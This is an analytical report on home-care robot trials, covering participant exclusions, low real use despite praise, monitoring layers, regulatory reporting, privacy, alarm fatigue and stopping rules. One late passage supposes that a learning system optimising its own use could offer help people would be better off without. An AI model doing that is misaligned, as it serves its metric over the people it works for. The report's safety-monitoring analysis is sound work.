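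On the worst night, early in the trial, a microphone in one man's flat wrongly registered some sound as a call for help at midnight, and the robot set off to find him. He was asleep behind a closed door. After searching for half an hour, the robot got stuck in a room behind a half-closed door and called for help, which woke him. He cancelled the task and went back to bed, leaving the robot where it was. Two hours later its battery was nearly flat, and it woke him again to ask for help reaching its dock.

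The engineers had planned and tested responses to a false alarm, a user the robot could not reach, and a robot active at night. They had never seen all three at once, and neither preliminary trial was long enough to make that likely. The robot would have passed a review that checked only whether the team had tested each known hazard.

Hobbit's arm was less dependable than MoveCare's navigation. The pick-up function worked without difficulty on only 18 per cent of the trial's 372 days. The project team put Hobbit's navigation success rate at over 98 per cent and said that users found this sufficient, but in the Swedish homes Frennert and colleagues found that all seven women disliked how the robot moved. It jerked, and if someone moved the furniture it could lose its position and run into things until a team member came to reset it. Both accounts can be true, because at ten trips a day a 98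 per cent success rate would still mean a failure about every five days, which a person living alone with the robot will remember better than the 49 successful trips.

Even a stationary robot needs a lot of support. Nine of the 30 people who had KaKa asked for technical help, and the team made 18 home visits and 32 phone calls in six weeks. In the Co-STAR trial, technical faults caused eight of the 37 missed sessions. One man's home internet kept dropping, and another man lost two days because he had unplugged the system.

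A team that finds a fault halfway through a trial has to choose between fixing it and keeping the trial consistent. Hobbit followed the same procedure in all three countries so that the results would be comparable. Frennert and colleagues came to think this was a mistake, since participants will report the same fault for weeks and may then stop using the robot. MoveCare made repairs during the trial. Its robots had been asking random memory questions, such as what the person in the next seat on the bus was wearing, and the team dropped these as soon as users rang to report that the robot had gone mad. Making repairs was clearly better for the participants, but it means that the 86 per cent is an average over several versions of the system and doesn't show how well the last version worked.

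### People missing from the results

Fourteen people joined the MoveCare robot trial, but the results cover only ten of them. Two of the four left out, both in Spain, had poor internet connections. One of these two dropped out, believing the system was broken, and the other continued with a robot that could barely move. The third, who at 92 was the oldest participant, kept the system switched off throughout. The fourth lived in an assisted living facility whose managers turned the robot off when the COVID-19 lockdown began.

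Luperto and colleagues explain why they left out each of these people, arguing that outside factors had spoiled their experience. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging how well the robot works under suitable conditions, but wrong for deciding whether to send it to another hundred homes, because some of those homes will have bad internet too. Of the 14 people, two could not use the robot properly solely because of bad internet, and a third did not want it. Medical trials usually guard against this problem by analysing everyone who enrolled. The team also replaced three robots after their motor controllers and batteries failed. Each replacement took about two weeks, which the 132 robot-weeks don't include.

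Co-STAR's usability score had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It averaged 80.8 out of 100, well above the usual benchmark of 68, but only six of the nine participants answered, and their scores ranged from 40 to 100. The other three had completed four of the 31 sessions between them, and one had completed none. Akinrintoyo and Salomons give ordinary reasons for the gaps, such as travel and scheduling, but the score still comes mostly from the people for whom the robot worked.

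Selection kept other people out of the trials. MoveCare accepted only people over 65 who lived independently in flats without pets, rugs or stairs. In Hong Kong, 19 of the 30 participants were under 70, and the team excluded people with disabling diseases that might limit their use of the robot. In Sweden, 28 people answered the advertisements, and the researchers chose the seven who best met the criteria and had suitable homes. However, the Swedish criteria required participants to have fallen in the past two years or to be afraid of falling, which made them closer to the group that such robots are for.

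These precautions are sensible in an early trial, but they mean that the longest record of a robot driving around older people's homes comes from tidy flats with alert occupants. The exception is in New Hampshire, where one of the households includes a man recovering from a hip fracture. He sometimes tries to get out of bed at night, and the robot is meant to raise the alarm when he does.

### What people said and what they did

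The seven Swedish women liked the Hobbit robot but hardly used it. They called it kind, found its eyes charming and thought that robots would be part of care in the future. Frennert and colleagues sat in the women's living rooms, read their diaries and interviewed each of them at least four times. They found that the women brought the robot out mostly when they had visitors. When alone, the women went back to their usual routines and tried the robot every day or every few days because they thought the researchers expected it.

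A retired engineer put her glasses case on the floor and asked the robot to pick it up. The robot said it had found the case, moved closer, and then said it could not detect an object. She nudged the case to where the robot seemed to be looking and waited a minute, then sent the robot away to charge and picked up the case with a gripper she already owned.

All seven women, including one aged 90, saw themselves as testing the robot on behalf of people older and frailer than they were. Their praise is hard to interpret because they were describing what they thought a better robot might do for somebody else, and perhaps being polite to researchers whose visits they enjoyed. A questionnaire would have recorded the praise but not how little they used the robot.

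Usage counts can mislead. Zhao and colleagues report that people used KaKa's features 23.4 times a day on average. About a third of those uses were calendar reminders, which the robot starts at set times, so people chose to use it about 15 times a day. The largest group, 21 people, spoke to KaKa 13 times a day in the first week and 3.5 times a day in the sixth, so a one-week trial would have overstated how often they later spoke to it almost fourfold. Another four people started at 52 times a day, dropped to 11 and climbed back to 21, while five held steady at around 19.

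The Co-STAR trial stopped after a week. Its participants completed 31 of a target of 63 sessions, but one person did three on the first day, and participants held sessions on only 26 of the 63 participant-days, or 41 per cent. Akinrintoyo and Salomons compare their result favourably with therapy delivered by family carers. In a large trial of that therapy, only 40 per cent of pairs managed two sessions a week, whereas six of the nine people with the robot did. The comparison is encouraging but weak, because it sets nine people's first week with a new robot against a much larger trial of something that families had to keep up.

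Co-STAR ran each session by itself, but carers were often involved. Four people had a carer with them for every session they completed, and the lack of an available carer was the most common reason for missing a session, accounting for ten of the 37 missed. A 98-year-old man who lived alone completed none because his children visited only occasionally. A woman who also lived alone could not swipe to unlock the tablet. People who lived with someone averaged 4.3 sessions, compared with 2.8 for people who lived alone, but most of that difference is due to one enthusiastic participant who lived with his partner and needed no help. Without him, the average for people who lived with someone is 3.0.

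Recording that someone lost interest can also hide a more specific reason for stopping. Akinrintoyo and Salomons attribute seven missed sessions to two women's loss of interest. Elsewhere they explain that one withdrew over privacy, having asked whether her name was "going to be everywhere", and the other gave up because the robot responded too slowly. A team that records a privacy concern as lost interest will probably try to make the activities more fun instead of addressing the concern.

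Akinrintoyo and Salomons found that their prototype often misunderstood people with dementia, so they used speech recognition adapted to the pauses and filler words in these users' speech. In the home trial, participants complained more that the robot did not react to what they had told it. Better speech recognition could not fix this because the team had written all the robot's lines before the trial.

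The New Hampshire results are positive but limited. *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026), an undergraduate thesis supervised by one of the robot's lead researchers, studied two carers who had lived with the robot for at least three months. Its preliminary finding was that the robot reduced their sense of burden. In September, UNH (2026) announced that participants had praised the robot's reliability and that it needed no daily maintenance. The announcement does not include the number of participants or how often the robot failed. Graduate students had been maintaining the prototype ten months earlier, and it would be useful to know what changed. The university plans a larger randomised trial with a standard set of care routines, which should provide better evidence.

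Only the wider MoveCare campaign compared homes with and without a robot. Luperto and colleagues found that people with a robot used the rest of the system significantly more but rated the system as a whole slightly less acceptable. In Sweden, by contrast, opinions were warm but use was low. Because neither use nor opinion can stand in for the other, a trial that reports only one leaves out something a family would want to know.

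### Whether remote supervision made people accept the robot

Luperto and colleagues conclude that remote supervision increased acceptance of the robots. Technicians could see each robot's position and status live and replay what it had done, so when a user called to complain, they could work out what had happened and explain it.

The man whom the robot woke at midnight rang several times. A few days later, he reported that the robot was standing motionless in the middle of the room. The log showed that he was standing in its way to see what it would do. He then became convinced that it moved around while he was out. The technicians found that he had come home for a couple of minutes and left again, which had started a task that the system then cancelled. Each time, they told him what they had found and he decided to carry on. At the end, he gave the robot the highest marks for how safe and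 comfortable he felt around it.

His case is good evidence that a prompt, specific explanation can keep someone in a trial after a fright. It doesn't establish that supervision raised acceptance overall, because there was no comparison group without supervision. Acceptance may also have risen because the engineers kept fixing the robots, or because people got used to them. The second round of the trial overlapped with the 2020 lockdown, when users were alone at home all day, and one woman asked to keep her robot for two more months because it was a support in a difficult time.

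A fair test of whether people like a mobile robot less without supervision would mean withdrawing supervision from people who live alone with one, which would be hard to justify to an ethics committee. A team could instead monitor every home and repair every fault, but explain the faults in detail in only half of the homes. That would separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of having a working robot.

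An explanation can make a person feel safer without changing the robot. The technicians in this trial gave explanations and also changed the robots. After the midnight episode, they made it harder for the robots to start tasks at night. A less scrupulous company could offer a friendly helpline and leave the robots as they were.

The final questionnaire was better designed than most. A team member who had not dealt with the participants gave it to them about a week after the robot had gone, which should have reduced the pressure to give kind answers. On a five-point scale, the median answer was 5 for feeling safe while the robot was driving, but only 2 for whether its driving helped them in everyday life. The researchers warn that the second question was ambiguous in translation, but people probably found the robot harmless and not especially useful.

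### Controlling a robot with paralysed muscles

Someone who cannot use his hands may reasonably accept more trouble to have a robot that fetches a drink than someone for whom it is only a convenience. Yang and colleagues studied a 39-year-old man who had had a spinal cord injury for 19 years. Doctors class his quadriplegia as complete, for both movement and sensation, but when he tries to move a paralysed wrist, faint electrical signals still reach the muscles of his forearm. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each arm, and software learned to recognise which movement he was attempting and turned it into a command for the robot.

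A recognition error could make the robot move, so the team filtered the signals heavily. The software checked them many times a second and issued a command only if at least six of the last 11 readings agreed. Filtering reduced the rate of false commands for the right hand from 8.3 to 0.5 per cent. In the first week, the software distinguished five right-hand movements with only 77 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent when the team cut the number of movements to three, though this left the participant with fewer commands.

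Over the 12 days he completed 11 kinds of task, including drinking through a straw, wiping his face and photographing his aquarium. In the second week, the tasks took between 2 and 12.5 minutes. His time to fetch a cup fell by about 33 seconds a day. Collecting a drink from the kitchen took him more than 12 minutes when he steered the whole way and about 8.5 minutes with automatic help, but he did this only three times.

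This robot's software changed more often than that of any other robot here. The researchers retrained it about twice a day because the sleeves slipped and the contact with the participant's skin varied. They did this even in the second week, when they held the rest of the setup fixed. Each version depended on how he was that day. One day in the first week, after a night without sleep, he seemed to miss several of the training cues. A bad night could therefore lead to a worse controller when he was least able to correct its mistakes.

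The main text reports no safety-critical collisions, but the supplement reports that a control error caused the robot's arm and wrist to touch the man's torso, without injuring him. The contact was probably gentle, because the robot is light and its motors stop when they meet resistance. But a man without sensation in his trunk might not feel an arm pressing on him, and someone else would have to check him for bruises. In the terms used here, the contact was at least a near miss, and it belongs in the main results with the task times.

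The protection was also uneven. A laser scanner slowed the robot's base near obstacles, but the arm, which came up to his face, had no such system. He watched it through the cameras. The emergency button was on the robot's head, where a researcher or carer could press it but he could not. He could still turn off gesture control by voice, and the robot moved between rooms only while he kept signalling. This last feature would suit many home robots because the machine stops if the person stops paying attention.

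A trial with one participant cannot show how often such errors happen or how the system would work for somebody else. The team had also recorded signals from a second man, aged 74, whose attempted movements were easier to recognise, but took the robot to the more severely paralysed of the two. That was the more informative choice for learning whether the idea works at all. The next stage would need several people and some days without a researcher in the house.

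### Whether acceptance has stood in for safety

In the accounts above, only two research teams state whether a robot touched a participant. Luperto and colleagues write that their robots never collided with a user or damaged the furniture, and Yang and colleagues mention the contact with the man's torso. Neither team reports how many adverse events occurred in all, including those unrelated to the robot. Ten people aged 65 to 84, living alone for months, will have some illnesses and bruises and quite possibly a fall, so when a paper mentions none, most likely nobody was counting them.

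MoveCare recorded no collisions over 132 weeks, which is some evidence of safety, but less than the duration suggests because the robots were idle 98 per cent of the time. Together they drove for about 488 hours, or roughly 20 days. Most of the serious problems that users reported began with something unexpected while the robot was idle, such as a power cut or a false alarm.

Counting collisions also misses some kinds of harm. A man in his seventies got out of bed twice in one night to deal with a robot. He could have tripped in the dark without the robot touching him, and the trial would still have had no collisions. In Sweden, several women pressed a button marked for rest when they wanted to send Hobbit back to its charger. The button also suspended the regular patrols and the reminders, so they had switched off part of the protection against lying undiscovered after a fall. They told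 the researchers only that these functions worked once in a while, and the researchers found the reason in the logs.

Researchers have mostly distinguished acceptance from safety. They asked whether people would accept a robot, and answered that question. Luperto and colleagues point out that users gave the navigation top marks although it did not always work. The Hobbit team measured how confident people were that they would not fall, and found no significant improvement after three weeks with a robot built partly to prevent falls.

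Using these answers to decide who should get a robot next causes confusion. Because acceptability was high, Zhao and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider subsidies for renting home robots. This is a small leap for a two-kilogram machine that stays on a shelf, where the main dangers are probably a missed reminder or a loss of privacy, but it would be reckless for a robot with wheels and an arm. Trust can also add to the risk, as it does when Brenda Marquis leaves Brian alone with the New Hampshire robot.

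The other two templates have the advantage of established safety measures. A car company testing in California has to report its collisions and system failures. In an insulin trial, a blood test shows when a patient is in danger, even if he feels well and likes the device. Home robot trials have no equivalent measure, and a satisfaction score can't replace one. New Hampshire's randomised trial could show whether a robot relieves carers, but it would have to be very large to establish how often one causes a fall. Researchers could still estimate that rate by pooling small studies if each published its falls, its near misses and the hours its robot spent moving.

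## What is monitored, and by whom

Pooling results from small trials works only if someone in each trial notices and records the falls and near misses. In a care home, that person is usually a nurse. In a private home at night, there may be nobody, so the trial team has to decide beforehand who will find out about an incident, how, and how soon.

### One night in one hallway

Late in the invented trial, after the remote operator has stopped watching live, an 84-year-old woman who lives alone asks the robot for a glass of water at bedtime. The robot brings it and sets off for its charger, but at 11 p.m. it loses its position in the hallway. As a fallback, it stops directly outside the bathroom, lowers its arm and waits. At 2 a.m. she gets up and finds the robot in her way. There is no room for her walking frame, so she edges past without it, one hand on the wall, and does not fall.

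The robot detected the first half of this event almost at once, because software can easily check whether it can still locate the robot. The second half looked normal because the sensors registered a person close to a stationary robot at 2 a.m., and the designers wanted the robot to stand still near people.

How the team ranked the fault determines whether anyone hears about it before the woman gets up. A robot stopped in the kitchen can wait until the team reads the nightly record, but one stopped between a bedroom and a bathroom needs a phone call, so the alert rule has to account for the room and the hour. With such a rule, somebody on call would have had three hours to steer the robot out of the way or warn her by phone.

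The record should include the time, the place, the software version, how long the robot stood there, who received an alert and when they responded. The most important fact is whether the woman had to walk round the robot, which only she can report. It is better to ask her this directly, because if a researcher asks whether everything was all right last night, she will probably say yes.

At the review, the team should class the event as a near miss and search the logs of the other nineteen homes for stops in hallways. It should also reconsider the fallback, which caused the hazard. No authority is likely to hear of the event, since she was not harmed. If she had broken her hip, the duty to report it would have depended on whether the law treated the robot as a medical device.

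### Four layers of monitoring

The machine's own checks run all day and cost little. They catch faults that engineers have listed, such as a flat battery or a lost position, but miss hazards that look like normal operation. They can also fail along with the software they check.

Remote staff can interpret situations that the software cannot. Driverless car companies rely on them, mostly for remote assistance rather than remote driving. The car sends a query, such as whether a lane is closed, and a person answers or suggests a route. The car's own software keeps control of the steering and brakes, so a slow connection delays the answer but not the braking. This arrangement would suit home robots too, since an operator could send the robot back to the kitchen while its own sensors keep it from bumping into the resident.

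One person can assist many machines only if they don't all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that, by the company's account, some answers came late and added to the congestion. In a home trial, a bad monthly update could strand twenty robots on the same night. A failure at an internet provider could also strand them, and would cut them off from the staff meant to help.

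Participants and carers are the only people who can report pain, fear or irritation. In the apartment trial, remote technicians could explain the robot's odd behaviour at night because the man rang them after it woke him. But participants sleep, forget, and sometimes keep quiet to be polite, and a carer sees only what happens during a visit. Relying on carers also adds to their work, which is why Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues include the change in carers' workload among the core results a trial should report.

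A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who regularly review a trial's accumulating data and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Its members are independent of the sponsor, so they can more easily make recommendations the sponsor will dislike. They can also see patterns across homes, such as a design fault that leads to blocked hallways in three homes and that each family would mistake for bad luck.

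FDA regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent in time, according to the law firm Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) proposed new advice, but MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, reports that it was still a draft in 2026, so guidance from 2006 remains in effect.

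AdvaMed, which represents device makers, complained that the draft seemed to be written mainly for drugs. It objected that the draft did not appear to allow for trials without a control group, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. This matters for home robots because some people over 70 will fall in any six months, and without a control group a committee has to judge from older data whether the number of falls is too high.

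A committee also works slowly and can review only the data that the trial collects. One that meets every three months would meet about twice while a given home had the robot, and by then the maker would have issued several updates. The committee should receive separate results for each software version, and the team should be able to call a meeting within days. A trial in twenty homes may not need a full committee. A geriatrician, a robotics engineer from another institution and somebody who has cared for a relative with dementia could do most of a full committee's work.

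### Measures that a team can count

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose core measures that include near misses, recovery time, false alarms per resident per day, and how often people mute, pause or opt out. They do not define each one precisely enough for two teams to get the same count. The following definitions are one way to make the measures that precise.

| Measure | What to count | How to report it |
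|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Each time the robot makes someone dodge, stumble, grab for support or leave a walking aid behind, without injury | Per 1,000 home-days, and per 100 hours of robot movement |
| False alarm | Each alert that reaches a person who checks and finds nothing that needs doing; three calls about one non-event count as three | Per home per day |
| Time to recover | Minutes from the start of the fault, even if nobody had noticed it yet, until the robot works normally again | The median and the longest |
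| Pause or mute | Each press or spoken command that stops the robot, its camera or its microphone, with the room, the time and the duration | Per home per week |
| Missed event | Each fall, near miss or fault that the team learned of from a call, a visit or a diary without having received an alert | As a share of all such events |

The last measure is not in their core set, but a team needs it because the false alarm rate alone would make a robot that never raises an alarm look perfect. Near misses need both denominators because a rate based only on hours of movement would hide the danger of a parked robot, like the one in the hallway that had not moved for three hours. For a fault like this, the team should also record how long the way to the bathroom stayed blocked.

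Pauses are harder to interpret, because an increase may mean that the robot has become annoying or that someone has learned where the pause button is. The team should ask people why they paused the robot before drawing conclusions, since a company that treats every pause as a failure will be tempted to make the button harder to find.

In longer trials, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues would also log failed dockings, network drops, remote resets and weekly requests for support. They recommend regularly reviewing a small set of these figures with carers, and keeping a short list of risks that names the person responsible for each.

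### Monitoring a system that learns during the trial

A learning algorithm that fails may keep producing decisions that look reasonable, so its failure can be harder to notice than a robot stopped in a hallway. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without dedicated monitoring, such failures can spread quickly and unnoticed through a trial.

The most detailed scheme for preventing this comes from a toothbrushing trial. Oralytics is a phone app linked to an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send each participant a prompt that encourages good brushing. It uses online reinforcement learning, so it learns from the results of its own choices during the trial. It updates every Sunday using data from all participants.

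*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) says the algorithm must protect participants and keep the data fit for analysis. Before the trial, the team lists every potential problem and grades it by severity.

| Grade | Failures watched | Response | Example from Oralytics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Far too many or too few prompts; the database fails to save data | Immediate email to the engineers, who must act at once | None caused by the algorithm as of spring 2024 |
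| Yellow | The algorithm cannot learn or personalise because data are missing or unreadable | Immediate email, but the repair is less urgent because a fallback takes over | As more people joined, the software exceeded a limit on data requests and received empty replies |
| Green | Anything that could distort the later analysis if nobody wrote it down | Document it | Some participants received blank schedules because one program did not wait long enough for another |

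The green example should have a more severe grade. Participants with blank schedules had no prompts scheduled, and too few prompts is a red failure under the team's own definition. The team may have graded it green because the learning algorithm was working properly and another program was at fault. That distinction helps engineers decide who should make the repair, but it makes no difference to the participant. For a home robot, the grade should depend on what could happen to the person, whichever component failed.

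Clinic staff discovered the blank schedules when a dashboard showed that only a small fraction of participants had prompts on their phones. The engineers fixed the problem the next business day. Automatic checks on the algorithm had not detected it, which is a good reason to have a person look at what participants receive.

Oralytics had three fallbacks. Each morning the system made a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that failed to get the new one could follow the last one it had received. If the system could not make a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of one half. If data arrived damaged or late, the system stored them but did not learn from them. All participants shared one model, so bad data from one toothbrush could otherwise have changed the prompts that others received.

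The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each enrolled for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven engineering problems that triggered fallbacks on 14 days. The worst were two outages of the learning service, each lasting two days, which affected 23 and 24 people. One participant's app data was missing for six consecutive days. The monitoring system detected all seven problems automatically, and because of the fallbacks the team did not have to improvise changes during the trial.

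It did not prevent all data loss. An engineering fault caused seven participants' data to be saved incorrectly, so the analysis covers only 72 of the 79. A robotics team that lost 9 per cent of its participants' records might lose its only record of a near miss.

These fallbacks suit an app whose worst mistake is an unwanted notification. A robot should never choose at random how close to come to a person. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a more suitable plan for an upcoming trial called ADAPT. If a weekly update fails, the system will keep using the most recent component that passed its checks. The ADAPT team will also log every use of a fallback to work out afterwards how often participants received something other than the intended system.

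Checking that an algorithm runs properly does not establish that what it has learned is true. After the Oralytics trial, the researchers examined a situation where the algorithm's estimates seemed to increasingly indicate that a morning prompt helped people who had been brushing badly. They then simulated the trial 500 times with no such benefit and saw much the same trend, so the original result was probably due to chance. In some other situations the learning was real. A robot could likewise infer that a woman prefers to be approached from the left after a few mornings when doing so happened to go well.

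*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes two kinds of monitoring in LS4L2, a trial of an app that encourages people to eat less salt. In the first, staff look for breakdowns by checking that each model update ran on time and comparing the result with a copy of the model that they fit on their own computers. The team found this way that software updates had disrupted data collection, and fixed the problem within days.

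The second kind tests whether the system's actions match its programmed or computed decisions. If the algorithm sets a 30 per cent chance of sending a notification in certain situations, the app should send one in about 30 per cent of them. The LS4L2 team compared the intended and actual rates in bands, found significant differences in three, and judged them acceptable. For the fetching robot, a similar check would compare the software's planned stopping distance with the distance measured by a separate sensor. The robot's team should decide before the trial how large a difference it will accept.

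### What a sponsor or company must report

In US device trials, serious problems must be reported quickly if they were unanticipated. The definition of an unanticipated problem, which the University of Utah IRB reproduces for its researchers, covers serious harm "caused by, or associated with" the device if the trial plan did not identify the harm's nature, severity or frequency. It also covers other unanticipated serious problems that affect participants' rights, safety or welfare.

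eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports* gives the investigator up to 10 working days to tell the sponsor and the ethics committee. The sponsor must evaluate the event immediately and send the results to the FDA, the ethics committees and the other investigators within 10 working days of first hearing about it. If both take the full time, the FDA hears about four weeks after the investigator did, by which time a robot with monthly updates may be running different software. According to the eCFR, sponsors of nonsignificant risk studies have the same duty.

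A sponsor could avoid some fast reports by listing every imaginable harm in the plan. The definition limits this, because a listed harm still counts as unanticipated if it is more severe or more frequent than the plan predicted. An ethics committee should therefore insist that the plan state how many times each harm is expected to occur. If a plan says only that "participants may fall", almost any number of falls could count as anticipated, but if it predicts about five falls in twenty homes, someone can see that ten is more than expected.

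Car companies have less time and less discretion when reporting crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, first ordered them to report crashes in 2021. NHTSA explains that the timely notice it received before then was limited and inconsistent between manufacturers. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current terms, which took effect in June 2025 and run until April 2028. It also covers driver assistance that steers and brakes under a person's supervision, but imposes fewer duties for it. The comparison below covers only automated driving.

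| | US device trials | US order on automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A serious, unanticipated problem associated with the device | A crash on a public road with the system engaged at any time from 30 seconds before it |
| Fast deadline | 10 working days for the investigator, then 10 for the sponsor | Five calendar days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, wheelchair user or other vulnerable road user |
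| Less serious events | Periodic progress reports | By the 15th of the next month for damage above 1,000 dollars, and for smaller damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |
| Unproven events | The sponsor evaluates the event first | An allegation is enough, even from a news report |
| Near misses | No general duty | No duty |

A company that fails to report a crash faces penalties of up to 27,874 dollars per violation per day. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval of the reporting for three years. The agency estimated that it would receive about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving, and it plans to turn the reporting order into a permanent regulation.

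Several of the 14 public comments on the plan asked for more data. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden, or of the total miles each fleet drives. It intends the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone, and NHTSA cautions that some crashes appear more than once. A register of home robot injuries should record home-days from the beginning so that injury rates can be calculated.

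The device rules and the car order also differ on injuries that involve no impact. If the woman in the hallway had fallen while edging past the robot, the device rules could cover her injury because it was associated with the robot. The car order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it would probably not cover an equivalent injury to a pedestrian who trips while walking round a stalled driverless car. Yet a vehicle can do harm by blocking the way. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Home trials should use the broader device definition and add the five-day deadline from the car order.

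If the law treats the fetching robot as a consumer product, neither set of duties applies. US manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, but a company has to recognise the defect first.

### The cost of constant observation

A system can record that the woman left her walking frame behind only if it monitors her route to the bathroom at night, when she may be half dressed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that older people value fall detection but resist constant recording, and that families sometimes want closer monitoring than the person being monitored would choose. If the participant has capacity, she should decide, even if she accepts a little more risk than her son would like.

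Processing data on the robot removes much of the intrusion. The robot turns what it senses into a short event summary, such as "hallway blocked, 11 p.m.", sends only that, and deletes the raw recording on a fixed schedule. Each person sees only what their job requires, so a carer might see the event summary and an engineer might see the wheel and position data, but neither sees video of the participant. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues suggest measuring how well a system does this, for example by the share of data it processes locally and the share of events it stores as summaries.

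Summaries contain only what somebody thought to include, so they are least useful for the surprises that a field trial is supposed to find. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to overwrite its video every ten minutes and save a clip only after a fault or when the participant asks. But a clip from 11 p.m. would show an empty hallway, so the robot would also have to save one whenever somebody passed it while it was stuck. A depth sensor, which records shapes and distances, could capture that moment in much less detail than a camera.

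Pausing the camera should not switch off the sensors that prevent collisions. Otherwise, a participant would have to choose between privacy in the bathroom and protection from being hit by the robot.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms begin to ignore alarms or switch them off. Suppose that each robot in the invented trial raises one false alarm a day, and that the participants have five falls, all of which the robots detect. Over 3,600 home-days, the person on call would receive 3,600 false alarms and five real ones, so only one alert in 721 would be a fall. Reducing the rate to one false alarm per home per month would leave 120 false alarms. One alert in 25 would then be real, and the person on call might still respond to each one.

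A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss some falls, so it is usually better to change what happens after detection. The robot can first ask the person whether she is all right and call somebody only if she says no or does not answer. The team can require two different sensors to agree before the system phones anyone at night. It can also use grades like those in Oralytics, so that a red event wakes somebody and a yellow one waits until morning.

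These remedies can also fail. A woman with dementia may say she is fine while lying on the floor, and being asked every night is a kind of false alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also want a system to hand over to a person when its confidence is low. This is sensible for any single decision but produces more alerts in total. The team therefore has to count false alarms and missed events together and adjust the rules for each home. It should also name one person to answer each alert, because if a message goes to four relatives, each may assume another has dealt with it.

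### Harm that does not appear in the logs

Automatic logs mostly record what the machine did. A person who stops bending, reaching and walking to the kitchen because a robot now fetches things may lose strength and balance, but the log will contain only a growing number of successful deliveries, which makes dependence on the robot look like success.

The LS4L2 trial of the salt app could not measure in the moment whether people chose food with less salt, so its algorithm learned from whether they opened the app within 30 minutes. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* acknowledges that somebody who had learned to choose well might stop opening the app, and the algorithm could treat that success as a failure. Conversely, a robot trained to increase its own use could learn to offer help that a person would be better off without.

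Distress can be just as hard to detect. A frightened man may sit in the bedroom with the door closed, and the robot will record nothing unusual. If he mutes the robot, the log will show that he pressed the button, but not why. Software that tries to read fear from his face would subject him to more observation and could easily be wrong, particularly if dementia or Parkinson's disease has changed his expressions.

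Somebody therefore has to monitor the participant as well as the robot. Before the robot arrives, a therapist could time the participant as she stands up and fetches a glass of water, and note which chores she does herself. The therapist could repeat this every two months, on one of the days without the robot, and ask her and her carer separately about sleep, worry and what she has stopped doing. Some decline is normal at 84, so a trial in twenty homes without a comparison group could not establish that the robot caused it. But the therapist could still notice that a participant can no longer make her own tea, while there may be time to help her relearn it.

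## Stopping rules and the arithmetic behind them

When a therapist finds that a participant can no longer make her own tea, or a robot blocks a hallway for three hours, somebody has to decide whether the trial continues. Teams write their stopping rules before the trial because, by the time such a problem appears, they have spent money, grown fond of the families, and can usually think of a reason why a particular fall was unusual. A rule has to specify how much of the trial stops and how much evidence is enough to stop it. The evidence threshold is hard to set because a trial in twenty homes produces very little evidence about serious harm.

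### One home, one stage or every robot

In its guidance on the artificial pancreas, the FDA asks sponsors for separate stopping rules for individual participants and for the whole study. Its example of a reason to halt the study is that three participants in a row have had to stop.

A rule of three in a row may suit a hospital study in which patients take their turn a few at a time. It would work badly for the fetching robot, because most of the robots run at the same time, so the homes have no natural order, and because runs of three are uncommon in a small group. Suppose each of the twenty participants has a 30 per cent chance of having to stop, so the team should expect to lose six. If the team numbered the homes, the chance of three in a row would be only 31 per cent. A rule that counted any three homes would halt the trial 96 per cent of the time. A team might consider a 10 per cent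 chance for each participant tolerable, but this rule would still halt the trial 32 per cent of the time, so the right number depends on how serious the reasons for stopping are.

How much should stop depends mainly on how many robots share the cause.

| What stops | When that is enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One home | The cause lies in that person, that room or what that robot has learned | The robot keeps leaving water on a low stool |
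| One function | The hazard comes from one thing the robot does | The arm catches a sleeve, so the team switches off every arm but leaves the reminders on |
| One stage | The hazard appears only with less supervision or frailer participants | A remote operator resumes live watching in the homes of people who live alone |
| Every robot | All the robots share the cause, or nobody knows the cause yet | After an update, a robot approaches someone from behind |

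When nobody knows the cause of a fault, the team should stop every robot and restart most of them once it has an explanation. If the team stopped the robot in only one home at first, the other nineteen households would remain exposed to a fault that may well be in the shared software.

### What the law requires once a risk is clear

eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* requires the sponsor of a US device trial to end every study, or part of a study, in which it finds that an unanticipated problem poses an unreasonable risk. The sponsor must do this within five working days of reaching that conclusion and within 15 working days of first hearing about the problem. The robots could therefore keep running for three weeks while the sponsor investigates. A team can halt a connected robot in minutes, so its own rule should be to pause first and investigate afterwards.

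The sponsor needs approval from both the ethics committee and the FDA to restart after such a stop, even for a nonsignificant risk study, which needed no application to the FDA at the start. A company might have its first real dealings with the agency when it asks to resume.

Sponsors also may not unduly prolong a study. If the data show that approval cannot be justified for a device in the highest risk class, the sponsor must end the study promptly. That rule would not cover most home robots, but the reason for it still applies to them. The Swedish women who brought out their robot mainly for visitors accepted its risks for very little benefit.

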